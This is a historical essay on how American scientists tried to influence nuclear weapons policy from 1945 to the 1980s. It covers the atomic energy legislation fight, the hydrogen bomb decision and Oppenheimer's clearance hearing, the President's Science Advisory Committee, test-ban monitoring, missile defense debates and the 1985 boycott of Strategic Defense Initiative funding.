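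McMahon's new committee gave the scientists somewhere to make their case. The military affairs committees of both houses were handling the War Department's May-Johnson bill, and a new committee with its own bill could take over atomic energy legislation from them. If McMahon's committee had not existed, the scientists might only have delayed May-Johnson.

The scientists came closest to overcoming resistance when Truman changed his mind, since he had urged Congress in October to support May-Johnson. He did not have to give up much, because both bills kept atomic energy in government hands and the final Act let him settle disputes between the commission and the military. His aide John Snyder had written an analysis criticising May-Johnson. The National WWII Museum's account of it mentions the neglect of peaceful research and the need for expert advice, but not the loss of staff. On this evidence,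 the scientists won mainly by persuading people, with help from a Senate committee that had its own reasons to listen. The exodus probably made officials more anxious to settle the matter, but there is little sign that it determined which bill they chose.

### The failure of international control

Most of the movement cared more about international control than about who ran the American program, and the scientists had good access to officials on that issue too. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency called the Tennessee Valley Authority, headed the committee's board of advisers. Oppenheimer was the board's chief scientist and began its work by teaching a two-day course in nuclear physics.

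The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using civilian nuclear plants to make bombs. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and own the plants that made bomb material, while countries kept only the safer activities. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant openly, which would warn everyone else.

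Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and by the spring of 1948 the talks were deadlocked.

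The scientists had tried to repeat their domestic success by appealing to the public. An October 1945 poll had found that only 17% of Americans wanted the UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs. The Federation asked the advertising industry for help, and from late summer 1946 popular radio programs carried messages about the atomic danger. Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, blames the campaign's failure on disagreements among the scientists, a shortage of money, and messages that frightened listeners without giving them anything useful to do. She considers the campaign the scientists' best hope of pushing Truman to negotiate further, but even a perfect campaign would have influenced only the American side.

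The scientists lacked Moscow's agreement, and withholding work would have been even less use in getting it. Stalin did not depend on American physicists. The threat of a strike might have worried Washington, but he would have welcomed it, because a strike would have hurt the American weapons program and improved his position.

The need for Soviet consent is only part of the explanation, because the two demands also required different things of Washington. A civilian commission left the United States with all its bombs, whereas international control meant eventually giving them up. In February 1946 a group that included the physicist I. I. Rabi proposed that the country stop producing bombs during negotiations as a sign of good faith. Truman could have ordered that without consent from Stalin or anyone else. Instead, the first test at Bikini went ahead on 1 July, less than three weeks after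 Baruch presented his plan.

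## The hydrogen bomb decision and the clearance hearings, 1947 to 1954

The General Advisory Committee gave scientists a permanent place in government, which they had lacked during the war. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Fermi, Rabi and Conant. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, part of the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, the committee had enough prestige to get Commission decisions reversed. Yet in January 1950 President Truman rejected its most important recommendation, and in June 1954 the Commission barred Oppenheimer from secret work.

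### The committee's case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than American intelligence had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wanted to respond by building the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. It would use an atomic explosion to ignite a fusion reaction in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

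The Commission asked the committee for advice on more than physics, including whether the country would use such a weapon and what military value it would have. Eight members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden, but he had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear some good arguments before he could recommend against the Super.

None of the eight members would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that the theory was very uncertain and that only exploding a device could show whether a design worked. The members still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A working bomb's power would have no upper limit, because adding more cheap deuterium would make the explosion bigger. The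 same report called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and for studies of how to make more bomb material, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to pledge unconditionally not to build it. They thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, and that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not believe an American program would deter a Soviet one, and they thought that if the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

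Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a more conditional policy. Under it, the United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the Super. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors. They didn't specify what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused.

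The committee's own estimate of the odds made its advice hard to follow. A president who accepted that estimate and still renounced the weapon would be relying on Soviet restraint, or on atomic bombs as a sufficient reply. David Lilienthal, now the Commission's chairman, agreed with the committee but told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that renunciation alone did not seem a convincing answer to the pressure for the Super.

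### Truman's decision

The weapon's supporters had started lobbying first. In early October Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos to see Edward Teller, who had been interested in a fusion bomb for years. Teller suggested that they persuade the Commission to build a reactor to make tritium, another form of hydrogen that the bomb would probably need. Lawrence and Alvarez went on to Washington, where within three days they had met the Commission's staff, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee and Senator McMahon. McMahon, whose bill the atomic scientists had supported in 1946, now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and became the Super's most energetic advocate.

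The Commission split over the Super. On 9 November Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised Truman not to develop it for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and to consider building the bomb if that failed. In their joint memorandum, reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners conceded that they could not finally settle the question.

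Truman referred the question of whether to build the hydrogen bomb to Acheson, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already told Johnson that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have one if the United States did not. In January they wrote a critique of the advisory committee's arguments. Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer, but Truman considered it confidential advice to the president, so the committee never had a chance to reply.

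On 31 January 1950 the three men took their recommendation to the White House. The meeting lasted about ten minutes. When Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, Truman interrupted to say that public excitement about the issue left him no choice. He directed the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible.

Teller had assured visiting members of Congress that the Super was at least theoretically possible, and they repeated this when the Joint Committee met in January. But the advisory committee had itself rated the chance of success as better than even, so Teller added little on the technical question. The split among eminent physicists probably mattered more, because it let Truman reject the committee's advice without appearing to reject scientific opinion. The Soviet test and the views of the Joint Chiefs and Congress also gave him strong reasons to go ahead whatever any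 physicist told him.

According to the Department of Energy's history, some commissioners and advisers lost the protection technical experts usually have because they opposed the Super on nontechnical grounds. McMahon told his colleagues that Oppenheimer's committee had gone far beyond its competence. The criticism is a little unfair, because the Commission had asked the committee about the weapon's use and military value, which physics alone could not determine.

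The scientists who opposed the Super hardly used the leverage they had. Some committee members talked of resigning on the day of Truman's announcement. Lilienthal urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest, and they stayed. In October 1949, Hans Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation to work on the bomb because he thought the world would not be worth preserving after a war fought with such weapons. His refusal did not stop the program, and he later joined it.

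Truman could order work on the hydrogen bomb, but its success depended on a design that scientists had yet to find. The original design was still unproven in March 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach. Los Alamos tested a full-scale device based on it in November 1952. The government had overruled its senior advisers on whether to pursue the weapon, but it still depended on a small group to work out how to build it.

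### A second weapons laboratory

Teller thought Los Alamos was pursuing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, and in 1951 he and his allies in the Air Force campaigned for a second laboratory. While there was only one, officials who suspected its staff were too cautious had no other designers to turn to. Oppenheimer and Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, led the opposition.

Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, finds the usual story of Teller against Oppenheimer incomplete. Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, a former naval air station near Berkeley where he was building a giant particle accelerator. Young Berkeley physicists had also run a successful experiment during a 1951 weapons test in the Pacific. In December 1951 another commissioner, Thomas Murray, asked Lawrence about a second laboratory. Lawrence proposed a small branch of his own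 laboratory, which would need little new money and already had people to start the work. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that this helped change their minds.

Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. It was at first meant to support Los Alamos. The devices it tested in 1953 and 1954 produced so much less energy than expected that some observers called them "fizzles". The laboratory still grew to more than 1,000 staff and a $14 million budget by 1954.

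Livermore could not have replaced Los Alamos in 1952, and it probably did little to speed up the first hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos tested two months after Livermore opened. It affected leverage later, once it had competent designers. A walkout at Los Alamos would then have delayed the government much less, and officials could ask each laboratory to criticise the other's claims. Livermore's first director, Herbert York, disagreed with Teller about the original dispute, concluding in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisory committee had been basically right.

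### Loyalty boards and clearances

A second laboratory made designers easier to replace, and the security rules let officials decide who could work as a designer. According to *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young, 1965), the wartime Army cleared some of the scientists it distrusted but kept them under surveillance. Those it rejected lost their jobs or moved to less sensitive work, and could not ask for a review.

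Truman created a loyalty program for federal employees with Executive Order 9835 in March 1947. Investigators checked each person's name against government files and looked further if they found something suspicious. A board in the person's agency then decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board.

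President Eisenhower replaced this system in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which required each person's employment to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The new standard covered drinking, sexual conduct and general unreliability as well as loyalty, so an agency could dismiss someone whose loyalty it did not question. The order also abolished the central review board and left the final decision to the head of the agency.

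Truman's program checked more than four million people and led to a few hundred dismissals or refusals to hire on loyalty grounds. Thousands more resigned or withdrew their applications while their cases were open. In January 1954 Eisenhower announced that more than 2,200 employees had left under his program, but that total included people who had resigned and people whose loyalty was not in question. Scientists made up a small part of these figures.

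The two orders did not directly govern most weapons scientists, who worked for universities and companies under contract and needed the Commission's own clearance. By late 1950 a doubtful case went through several stages, as Young describes:

1. The FBI investigated the person's character, associations and loyalty.
2. The Commission's local manager reviewed the FBI's report. He could grant a clearance, but only the general manager in Washington could refuse or revoke one.
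3. If doubts remained, a security officer could interview the person informally.
4. If that did not settle the matter, the person received a letter setting out the charges in as much detail as secrecy allowed.
5. The person could answer in writing and appear before a local Personnel Security Board with a lawyer and witnesses.
6. The board made a recommendation to the local manager, who sent his own recommendation to the general manager.
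7. If the local manager recommended against clearance, the person could appeal to a Personnel Security Review Board in Washington. Its advice went to the general manager, who made the final decision.

People already in the program gained the right to a hearing in April 1948. Applicants gained it in September 1950, and before then the Commission could reject them based on the FBI's report alone. Even at a hearing, the accused could not question anyone the FBI had designated a confidential informant. Contractors could keep an employee who lost his clearance if they had unclassified work for him, but this did little for bomb designers, whose work was classified.

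A favourable ruling gave little protection, as the case of Edward Condon showed. Condon, a physicist who had advised McMahon's Senate committee in 1945, directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee, chaired by Representative J. Parnell Thomas, called him one of the weakest links in the country's atomic security. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him days before, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July. The accusations continued, and in 1951 he left for the Corning Glass Works.

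Corning did military research, so Condon needed a clearance there too. A regional board granted it in July 1954, but the secretary of the navy suspended it in October. Young notes that in January the secretary of defense had given the heads of the armed services the power to overrule such boards. Although three bodies had cleared him, Condon withdrew his application in December and resigned as Corning's research director.

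### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the Commission. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide on the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. In December Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, presented him with the charges. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly as a consultant, but he asked for a hearing.

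Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and donations before and during the war, which the Army had largely known about when it hired him. The most damaging evidence was about his friend Haakon Chevalier, who told him in early 1943 about a way of passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months before mentioning the approach to security officers and then gave them a false account to protect Chevalier. He admitted at the hearing that he had lied.

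The last charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged others from working on it. He testified that the advisory committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent and unqualified. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, reminded him that he had signed a statement that the bomb should never be produced. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints the exchange, in which Oppenheimer conceded that the statement had opposed the program itself and not only a crash effort.

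The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the army. The board had spent the previous week reading FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw. The FBI had also been listening to his conversations with those lawyers and passing reports to Strauss. Bethe, Fermi, Conant and many others testified for Oppenheimer. Teller said he considered him loyal but would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

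Rabi questioned why the government was holding a hearing at all, telling the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The Commission had used Oppenheimer's services only three times in the previous two years, for six days in total. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, used this as an argument against him. One of the opinions the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) published with its ruling quotes Nichols's view that Oppenheimer was "far from being indispensable".

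The Gray board found unanimously that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority objected to his disregard for security rules and found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 28 June the Commission also ruled against him, four to one, with Smyth dissenting. In its majority opinion, the Commission based the decision on his associations and on what it called defects of character, and said it had not relied on his hydrogen bomb advice.

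The Commission announced the decision on 29 June, one day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract and accompanying clearance were due to expire. It could have ended his access by letting the contract lapse. The ruling had some practical effect, because a lapse would have left other agencies freer to consult him, but it also damaged his reputation in a way that a lapse would not have.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the ruling. Her department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities. She found that the Commission had violated its own rules and treated him unfairly, and that later evidence had strengthened the case for his loyalty. She concluded that the proceedings had more to do with discrediting him in debates over nuclear weapons than with protecting secrets. Granholm did not decide whether he should have had a clearance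 in 1954.

### Effects on scientists and on weapons work

Weapons work did not noticeably slow. Hundreds of Los Alamos scientists signed a protest against the Gray board's recommendation, but they kept working. Two weeks after the ruling, the General Advisory Committee (1954) met at Los Alamos and in Albuquerque with all but one of its members present. Oppenheimer stayed on as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and never advised the government on secret matters again. Teller kept his influence in Washington but lost many of his friends among physicists.

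It is harder to tell how many scientists kept quiet because of the case, since people seldom record the advice they decide not to give. Scientists had reason to be careful. Although the board had assured witnesses that the Commission would not release their testimony, the Commission published the transcript in June, as the Federation of American Scientists complained in its newsletter that month. Anyone who gave unwelcome advice could now expect a future investigator to read it back to him. But outspoken scientists had been in trouble before 1954. Von Hippel dates the Federation's decline to 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union and the FBI began watching supporters of arms control more closely.

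Scientists continued to advise the government after the ruling, although some people see it as the end of the atomic scientists' political influence. In the summer of 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a secret study of how to prevent a surprise attack, and dozens of scientists and engineers took part. Less than four years after the ruling, scientists were advising the president in the White House, following the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957.

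The quick recovery suggests that the government still needed scientific advice and that most scientists were still willing to give it. That willingness limited their leverage. If Bethe, Rabi and the other leading physicists had refused to advise the government until it restored Oppenheimer's clearance, officials would have had to weigh losing a whole group of experts. Because the others kept advising, the government lost only one consultant, whom it had hardly been using.

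## White House advisers and outside critics, 1957 to 1988

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles could soon reach their cities, and within weeks the Army and the Air Force were promoting rival systems to shoot down missiles. President Eisenhower had to judge these proposals, but most of the people who understood them worked for the services seeking money for them.

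### A committee inside the White House

According to the Eisenhower Library, Eisenhower made James Killian his full-time science adviser on 3 November. On 21 November he moved an existing advisory group from a lesser office into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee, or PSAC. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a history by two physicists who criticized government secrecy, describes how it worked. Eighteen scientists and engineers served four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month. They supervised panels on particular subjects, which drew in several hundred more scientists. Their main job was to help the president and his budget office check what the agencies told them.

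A president usually has plenty of technical information from his own departments, as Primack and von Hippel point out, but Eisenhower had lacked someone on his own staff who could tell him whether to believe it. In June 1957 Lewis Strauss brought Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence to see him, and they said further testing would let them build bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower became less willing to stop testing. After November he could ask Killian about such claims the same day.

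Eisenhower consulted PSAC about missile defense and decided not to deploy it, because the technology was inadequate. On the committee's advice he also created a civilian post in the Pentagon, the director of defense research and engineering, to supervise the services' research. Herbert York, a PSAC member who had run Livermore, took the job.

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, succeeded Killian in 1959. In late 1960 Eisenhower sent him to Strategic Air Command headquarters in Omaha to examine the plan for nuclear war. Kistiakowsky reported that it assigned far more weapons to many targets than were needed to destroy them. The finding dismayed Eisenhower, but he approved the plan.

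Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT, advised President Kennedy from 1961. During the campaign, Kennedy had attacked the Eisenhower administration for failing to deploy a missile defense. Once he was in office, his science advisers persuaded him that such a defense still would not work, and he held off deploying one despite pressure from the generals.

PSAC's members did not threaten to withhold anything. Both presidents listened to them because they wanted help resisting their own armed forces, and could stop whenever they chose.

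### What seismographs could detect

The committee's best-known success began with public alarm about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini contaminated an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing, as von Hippel recounts. A Senate subcommittee later questioned Pauling about whether Communists had helped him.

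Inside the government, officials argued over whether the Soviet Union could cheat on a test ban. In the spring of 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe reported that a monitoring network could catch most Soviet tests. PSAC then advised Eisenhower that a halt to testing would benefit the United States, partly because it was ahead in warheads. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed. Eisenhower proposed that experts from East and West first study whether a ban could be policed.

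The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the Western delegation. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect because they left radioactive debris. Underground tests were harder because their seismic signals resembled those of some of the thousands of earthquakes that seismographs record each year.

One way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every seismic station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion. The method fails if the signal is too faint for the first movement to be seen above background noise.

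The experts proposed about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They estimated that this network could identify about 90% of the earthquakes on land that were as strong as an underground explosion of five kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 such events a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

This estimate relied heavily on one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in September 1957. More underground tests in October 1958 showed that the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed and that the first movement was harder to read. The proposed network would do at about 20 kilotons what they had expected it to do at five.

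Teller, who opposed a ban, encouraged colleagues to look for ways to evade one. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of about 300, so a 30-kiloton explosion would look like one of 0.1 kilotons. Bethe favoured a ban, but he accepted the theory and had to explain it to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959. Supporters of a ban replied that a cheat would have to dig an enormous hole without anyone noticing. When American scientists tried the method in a salt cavity in 1966, the signal fell by a factor of about 70, much less than Latter had calculated but still significant.

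The more events the network could not identify, the more inspections a treaty would need. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. Von Hippel says this dispute is why the two countries failed to agree on a complete ban.

The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water without inspectors on the other's territory. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in those three places but allowed them underground. Teller urged the Senate to reject it, arguing that the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop missile defenses. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

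The treaty's supporters made concessions to win those votes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would support it only if the government kept up an energetic program of underground tests and funded the weapons laboratories well. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had upset the public most, but weapons designers could continue most of their work. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

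PSAC deserves some of the credit. Without its advice, Eisenhower would have heard mainly from officials who thought a ban was impossible to police. But he and Kennedy both wanted an agreement, so the scientists helped two willing presidents overcome resistance from their own departments. Many of the scientists preferred a complete ban, which they did not get.

### Rivals in the Pentagon

By the mid-1960s the president had many other sources of technical advice. The director of defense research and engineering ranked just below the deputy secretary of defense and had a large staff. The Defense Science Board, whose 24 members came mainly from defense industries, advised the secretary. About 40 academic scientists, mostly theoretical physicists, worked on secret problems for the Pentagon as members of a group called Jason.

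Missile defense showed how much PSAC's position had weakened. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who opposed deployment, invited all the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to meet President Johnson. According to Primack and von Hippel, everyone advised against deployment except John Foster, the research director at the time, whose post Eisenhower had created on PSAC's advice.

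Johnson was unmoved. Congressional committees were demanding a system, and on 14 September Richard Nixon threatened to make the lack of one an issue in the 1968 election. Four days later McNamara gave a speech announcing a light defense against China. In it he named seven of the scientists as opponents of a heavier system against the Soviet Union, but he didn't mention that all of them except Foster had opposed the light system too.

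The Vietnam War also damaged relations between scientists and the government. Jason scientists had helped plan a barrier of electronic sensors to stop supplies moving into South Vietnam. Science for the People, an activist group, later interviewed Jason members about their war work and published a critical report. Kistiakowsky, who had worked on the barrier, cut his ties with the Pentagon in 1968 in protest against the war, but the Pentagon had other advisers and the bombing continued.

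### The supersonic transport

President Nixon's quarrel with his advisers became public over the supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. In 1963 Kennedy had committed the government to developing it. By 1969 Boeing's design had grown to 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target, and its sonic boom had grown with it.

Nixon ordered two reviews of the program. A committee of senior officials received discouraging reports from its panels on economics, noise and foreign competition. A panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, a PSAC member, recommended that the government end its support for the program. Nixon approved it anyway in September 1969. His officials tried to keep the documents from both reviews secret, but a congressman soon obtained the committee's.

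Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, opposed the supersonic transport (SST) in the spring of 1969. A year later he supported it, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier." Von Hippel and Primack (1972) had such cases in mind when they accused the executive branch of exploiting its advisers politically while concealing their advice.

Garwin was also a consultant to the White House, but he didn't think this obliged him to keep quiet. After DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He told them that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The SST's noise was 125 decibels on the scale used for aircraft, and the limit for new subsonic jets was 108. Every ten decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so a difference of 17 is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50.

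In May 1970 the House approved the money by only 176 votes to 172, after years of easy majorities. The Senate rejected it 52 to 41 in December, and the program ended the following March.

Garwin's testimony was only part of the reason Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport (SST). William Shurcliff, a physicist who had worked for Vannevar Bush during the war, had campaigned against sonic booms since 1967. His league had about 4,000 members, and he wrote many of its press releases at home in the evenings. Primack and von Hippel credit him more than anyone else with preventing SST flights over the United States. Economists, environmental groups and candidates in the 1970 elections also opposed the aircraft. Garwin could explain its faults with unusual authority, but Congress had the power to cut off its funding and PSAC did not.

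### Nixon abolishes the committee

In January 1973, shortly after his re-election, Nixon abolished PSAC and the office that supported it. He gave some of the science adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research.

CAMD's *White House Office of S&T Policy*, a reposted article, offers several explanations. By the late 1960s, PSAC had less to do with national security and was busy managing the government's growing research system. White House aides suspected it of lobbying for universities. Vietnam had added to the tension, and several members had publicly opposed defense programs that Nixon favoured.

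The public opposition probably explains why Nixon wanted to get rid of the committee, but not why he could do so with little political damage. Johnson had ignored nearly unanimous advice on missile defense in 1967, before Garwin testified about the SST. Primack and von Hippel think scientists had owed much of their influence to the shock of Sputnik, which wore off once the United States was clearly ahead in missiles and space. By 1973 the Pentagon could also give a president technical advice on weapons, so he needed PSAC only if he wanted an independent opinion of the Pentagon's own plans.

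In 1976 Congress restored part of the system by passing a law, with President Ford's support, that created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in the White House. A president could no longer abolish the office without Congress, but he could still leave it out of decisions. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a huge program to defend the country against nuclear missiles. His science adviser, George Keyworth, had learned of the plan only days before.

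### A one-day strike at MIT

Some scientists tried withholding their work. On 4 March 1969, faculty and students at MIT stopped research for a day to protest against the military uses of science and the Vietnam War. They held talks and discussions instead, and other universities organised similar events.

The organisers intended the one-day stoppage mainly to start a debate, and it was too short to delay any weapon. It produced a lasting organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which took part in most later disputes about missile defense. Protests at MIT continued through 1969, many against its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems.

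MIT responded by separating itself from the laboratory, which became independent in 1973 as the Draper Laboratory. The protesters had changed what the university did, but the government kept its guidance designers, who went on working on missiles at Draper.

### The public fight over missile defense

Opponents of missile defense did better, with help from suburban residents. The Army planned to put interceptors in the suburbs of major cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. The long-range interceptors carried nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, because without modern homing devices they could not be relied on to hit a missile directly. Many residents were afraid of an accident.

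In March 1968 Garwin and Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the system. The attacker could release balloons as decoys alongside its warheads. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow the balloons, so they would follow the same path as the heavy warheads, and the defender's radar might be unable to tell them apart. An attacker could also explode a warhead high up to blind the radar. Either method would be much cheaper than the defense.

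The article gave members of Congress arguments to use on behalf of worried suburban residents. In March 1969 Nixon moved most of the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. That month Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified against missile defense before a Senate subcommittee. They also warned of an arms race, but opponents of the system increasingly concentrated on its technical faults, hoping these would persuade senators whatever their politics.

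Defense Secretary Melvin Laird promised the senators a list of independent scientists who supported the Safeguard system. The subcommittee invited four of the eight scientists on the list, and three agreed to come, including Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner. None of the three tried to answer the technical objections. Teller and Wigner supported Safeguard as a first step toward the large defense against the Soviet Union that Nixon had said he did not want.

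Foster also told Congress that a secret panel had found the equipment would do what the Pentagon wanted. Sidney Drell, a physicist on that panel, replied that Foster was crediting its members with recommendations they hadn't made. Senators without access to the report could have learned this only from a panel member willing to contradict an official in public.

Safeguard survived in August 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie in the Senate. According to von Hippel, the administration saw that support was slipping and decided to trade the system away. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its 1974 protocol limited each superpower to one site with 100 interceptors. Von Hippel also credits private meetings at which American scientists made similar arguments to Soviet colleagues.

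The critics' success is hard to separate from other causes, since Nixon also wanted an arms agreement with Moscow. But many of the same experts had made much the same case to Johnson in private in 1967 and lost. They did better once senators could vote on the funding and had constituents who wanted the interceptors gone.

### The pledge to refuse "Star Wars" money

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) revived the argument on a larger scale. Its managers hoped to destroy missiles with lasers, particle beams and small interceptors, some based in space. In 1985 they began inviting universities to apply for research money.

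Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a boycott of SDI funding. As Physics Today reported that July, a graduate student, Lisbeth Gronlund, and a postdoctoral researcher, David Wright, led the effort at Cornell. Signers promised not to seek or accept SDI money and urged others to do the same.

The organisers recruited a large part of their profession. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers at Princeton had signed. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers told the Christian Science Monitor for *Scientists lining up for and against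 Reagan's ‘star wars’* that nearly 60% of the faculty in the 20 top-ranked departments had signed.

Anyone could have turned down the money in silence, as *Interface with the Public*, a teaching text from the American Physical Society, notes. The signers withheld their labour publicly because they expected officials to present every university contract to Congress as an endorsement. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist and the daughter of Eisenhower's adviser, made this argument in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986). She also warned that the money could bring secrecy to campuses and push students into weapons work.

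Other academics thought the boycott itself threatened universities. "SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom," an essay in *The Scientist*, argued that colleagues should judge research on its academic merit and not pressure one another over which causes were just.

Academics won at least one small concession from the SDI office, which changed its description of a research consortium after the presidents of MIT and Caltech objected that it used their institutions' names when only a few of their faculty had joined. But the office had no trouble finding researchers. Dwight Duston, an official in the office that funded them, said, "We don't really get excited by two or three universities." By August 1985 academic scientists had sent in nearly 2,000 applications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges*.

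### Why the work continued

Duston could be relaxed because universities did so little of the work. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, broke down the contracts for fiscal 1985. The data were incomplete but covered $959 million.

| Recipient | Contracts | Amount (millions) | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the United States | 759 | $799.7 | 83.4% |
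| Nonprofit organisations other than universities | 37 | $78.0 | 8.1% |
| Energy Department laboratories | 52 | $62.9 | 6.6% |
| Universities and colleges | 66 | $18.6 | 1.9% |
| Foreign firm | 1 | $0.1 | less than 0.1% |

If every university had refused, the program would have lost less than 2% of this work, and managers could have offered much of that share to companies or laboratories. The program might also have lost ideas that only university researchers would have had, but that loss would have shown up only years later.

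Many of the signers were also not people the program needed. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to its director, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic and that only a small percentage of technical and engineering staff had signed. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

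Many physicists who disliked the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) still favoured some research on it. In March 1986 the Union of Concerned Scientists released a survey of 549 physicists chosen at random. They opposed deploying a system by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%. Since SDI was still officially a research program, a physicist could oppose deployment and still accept a research contract.

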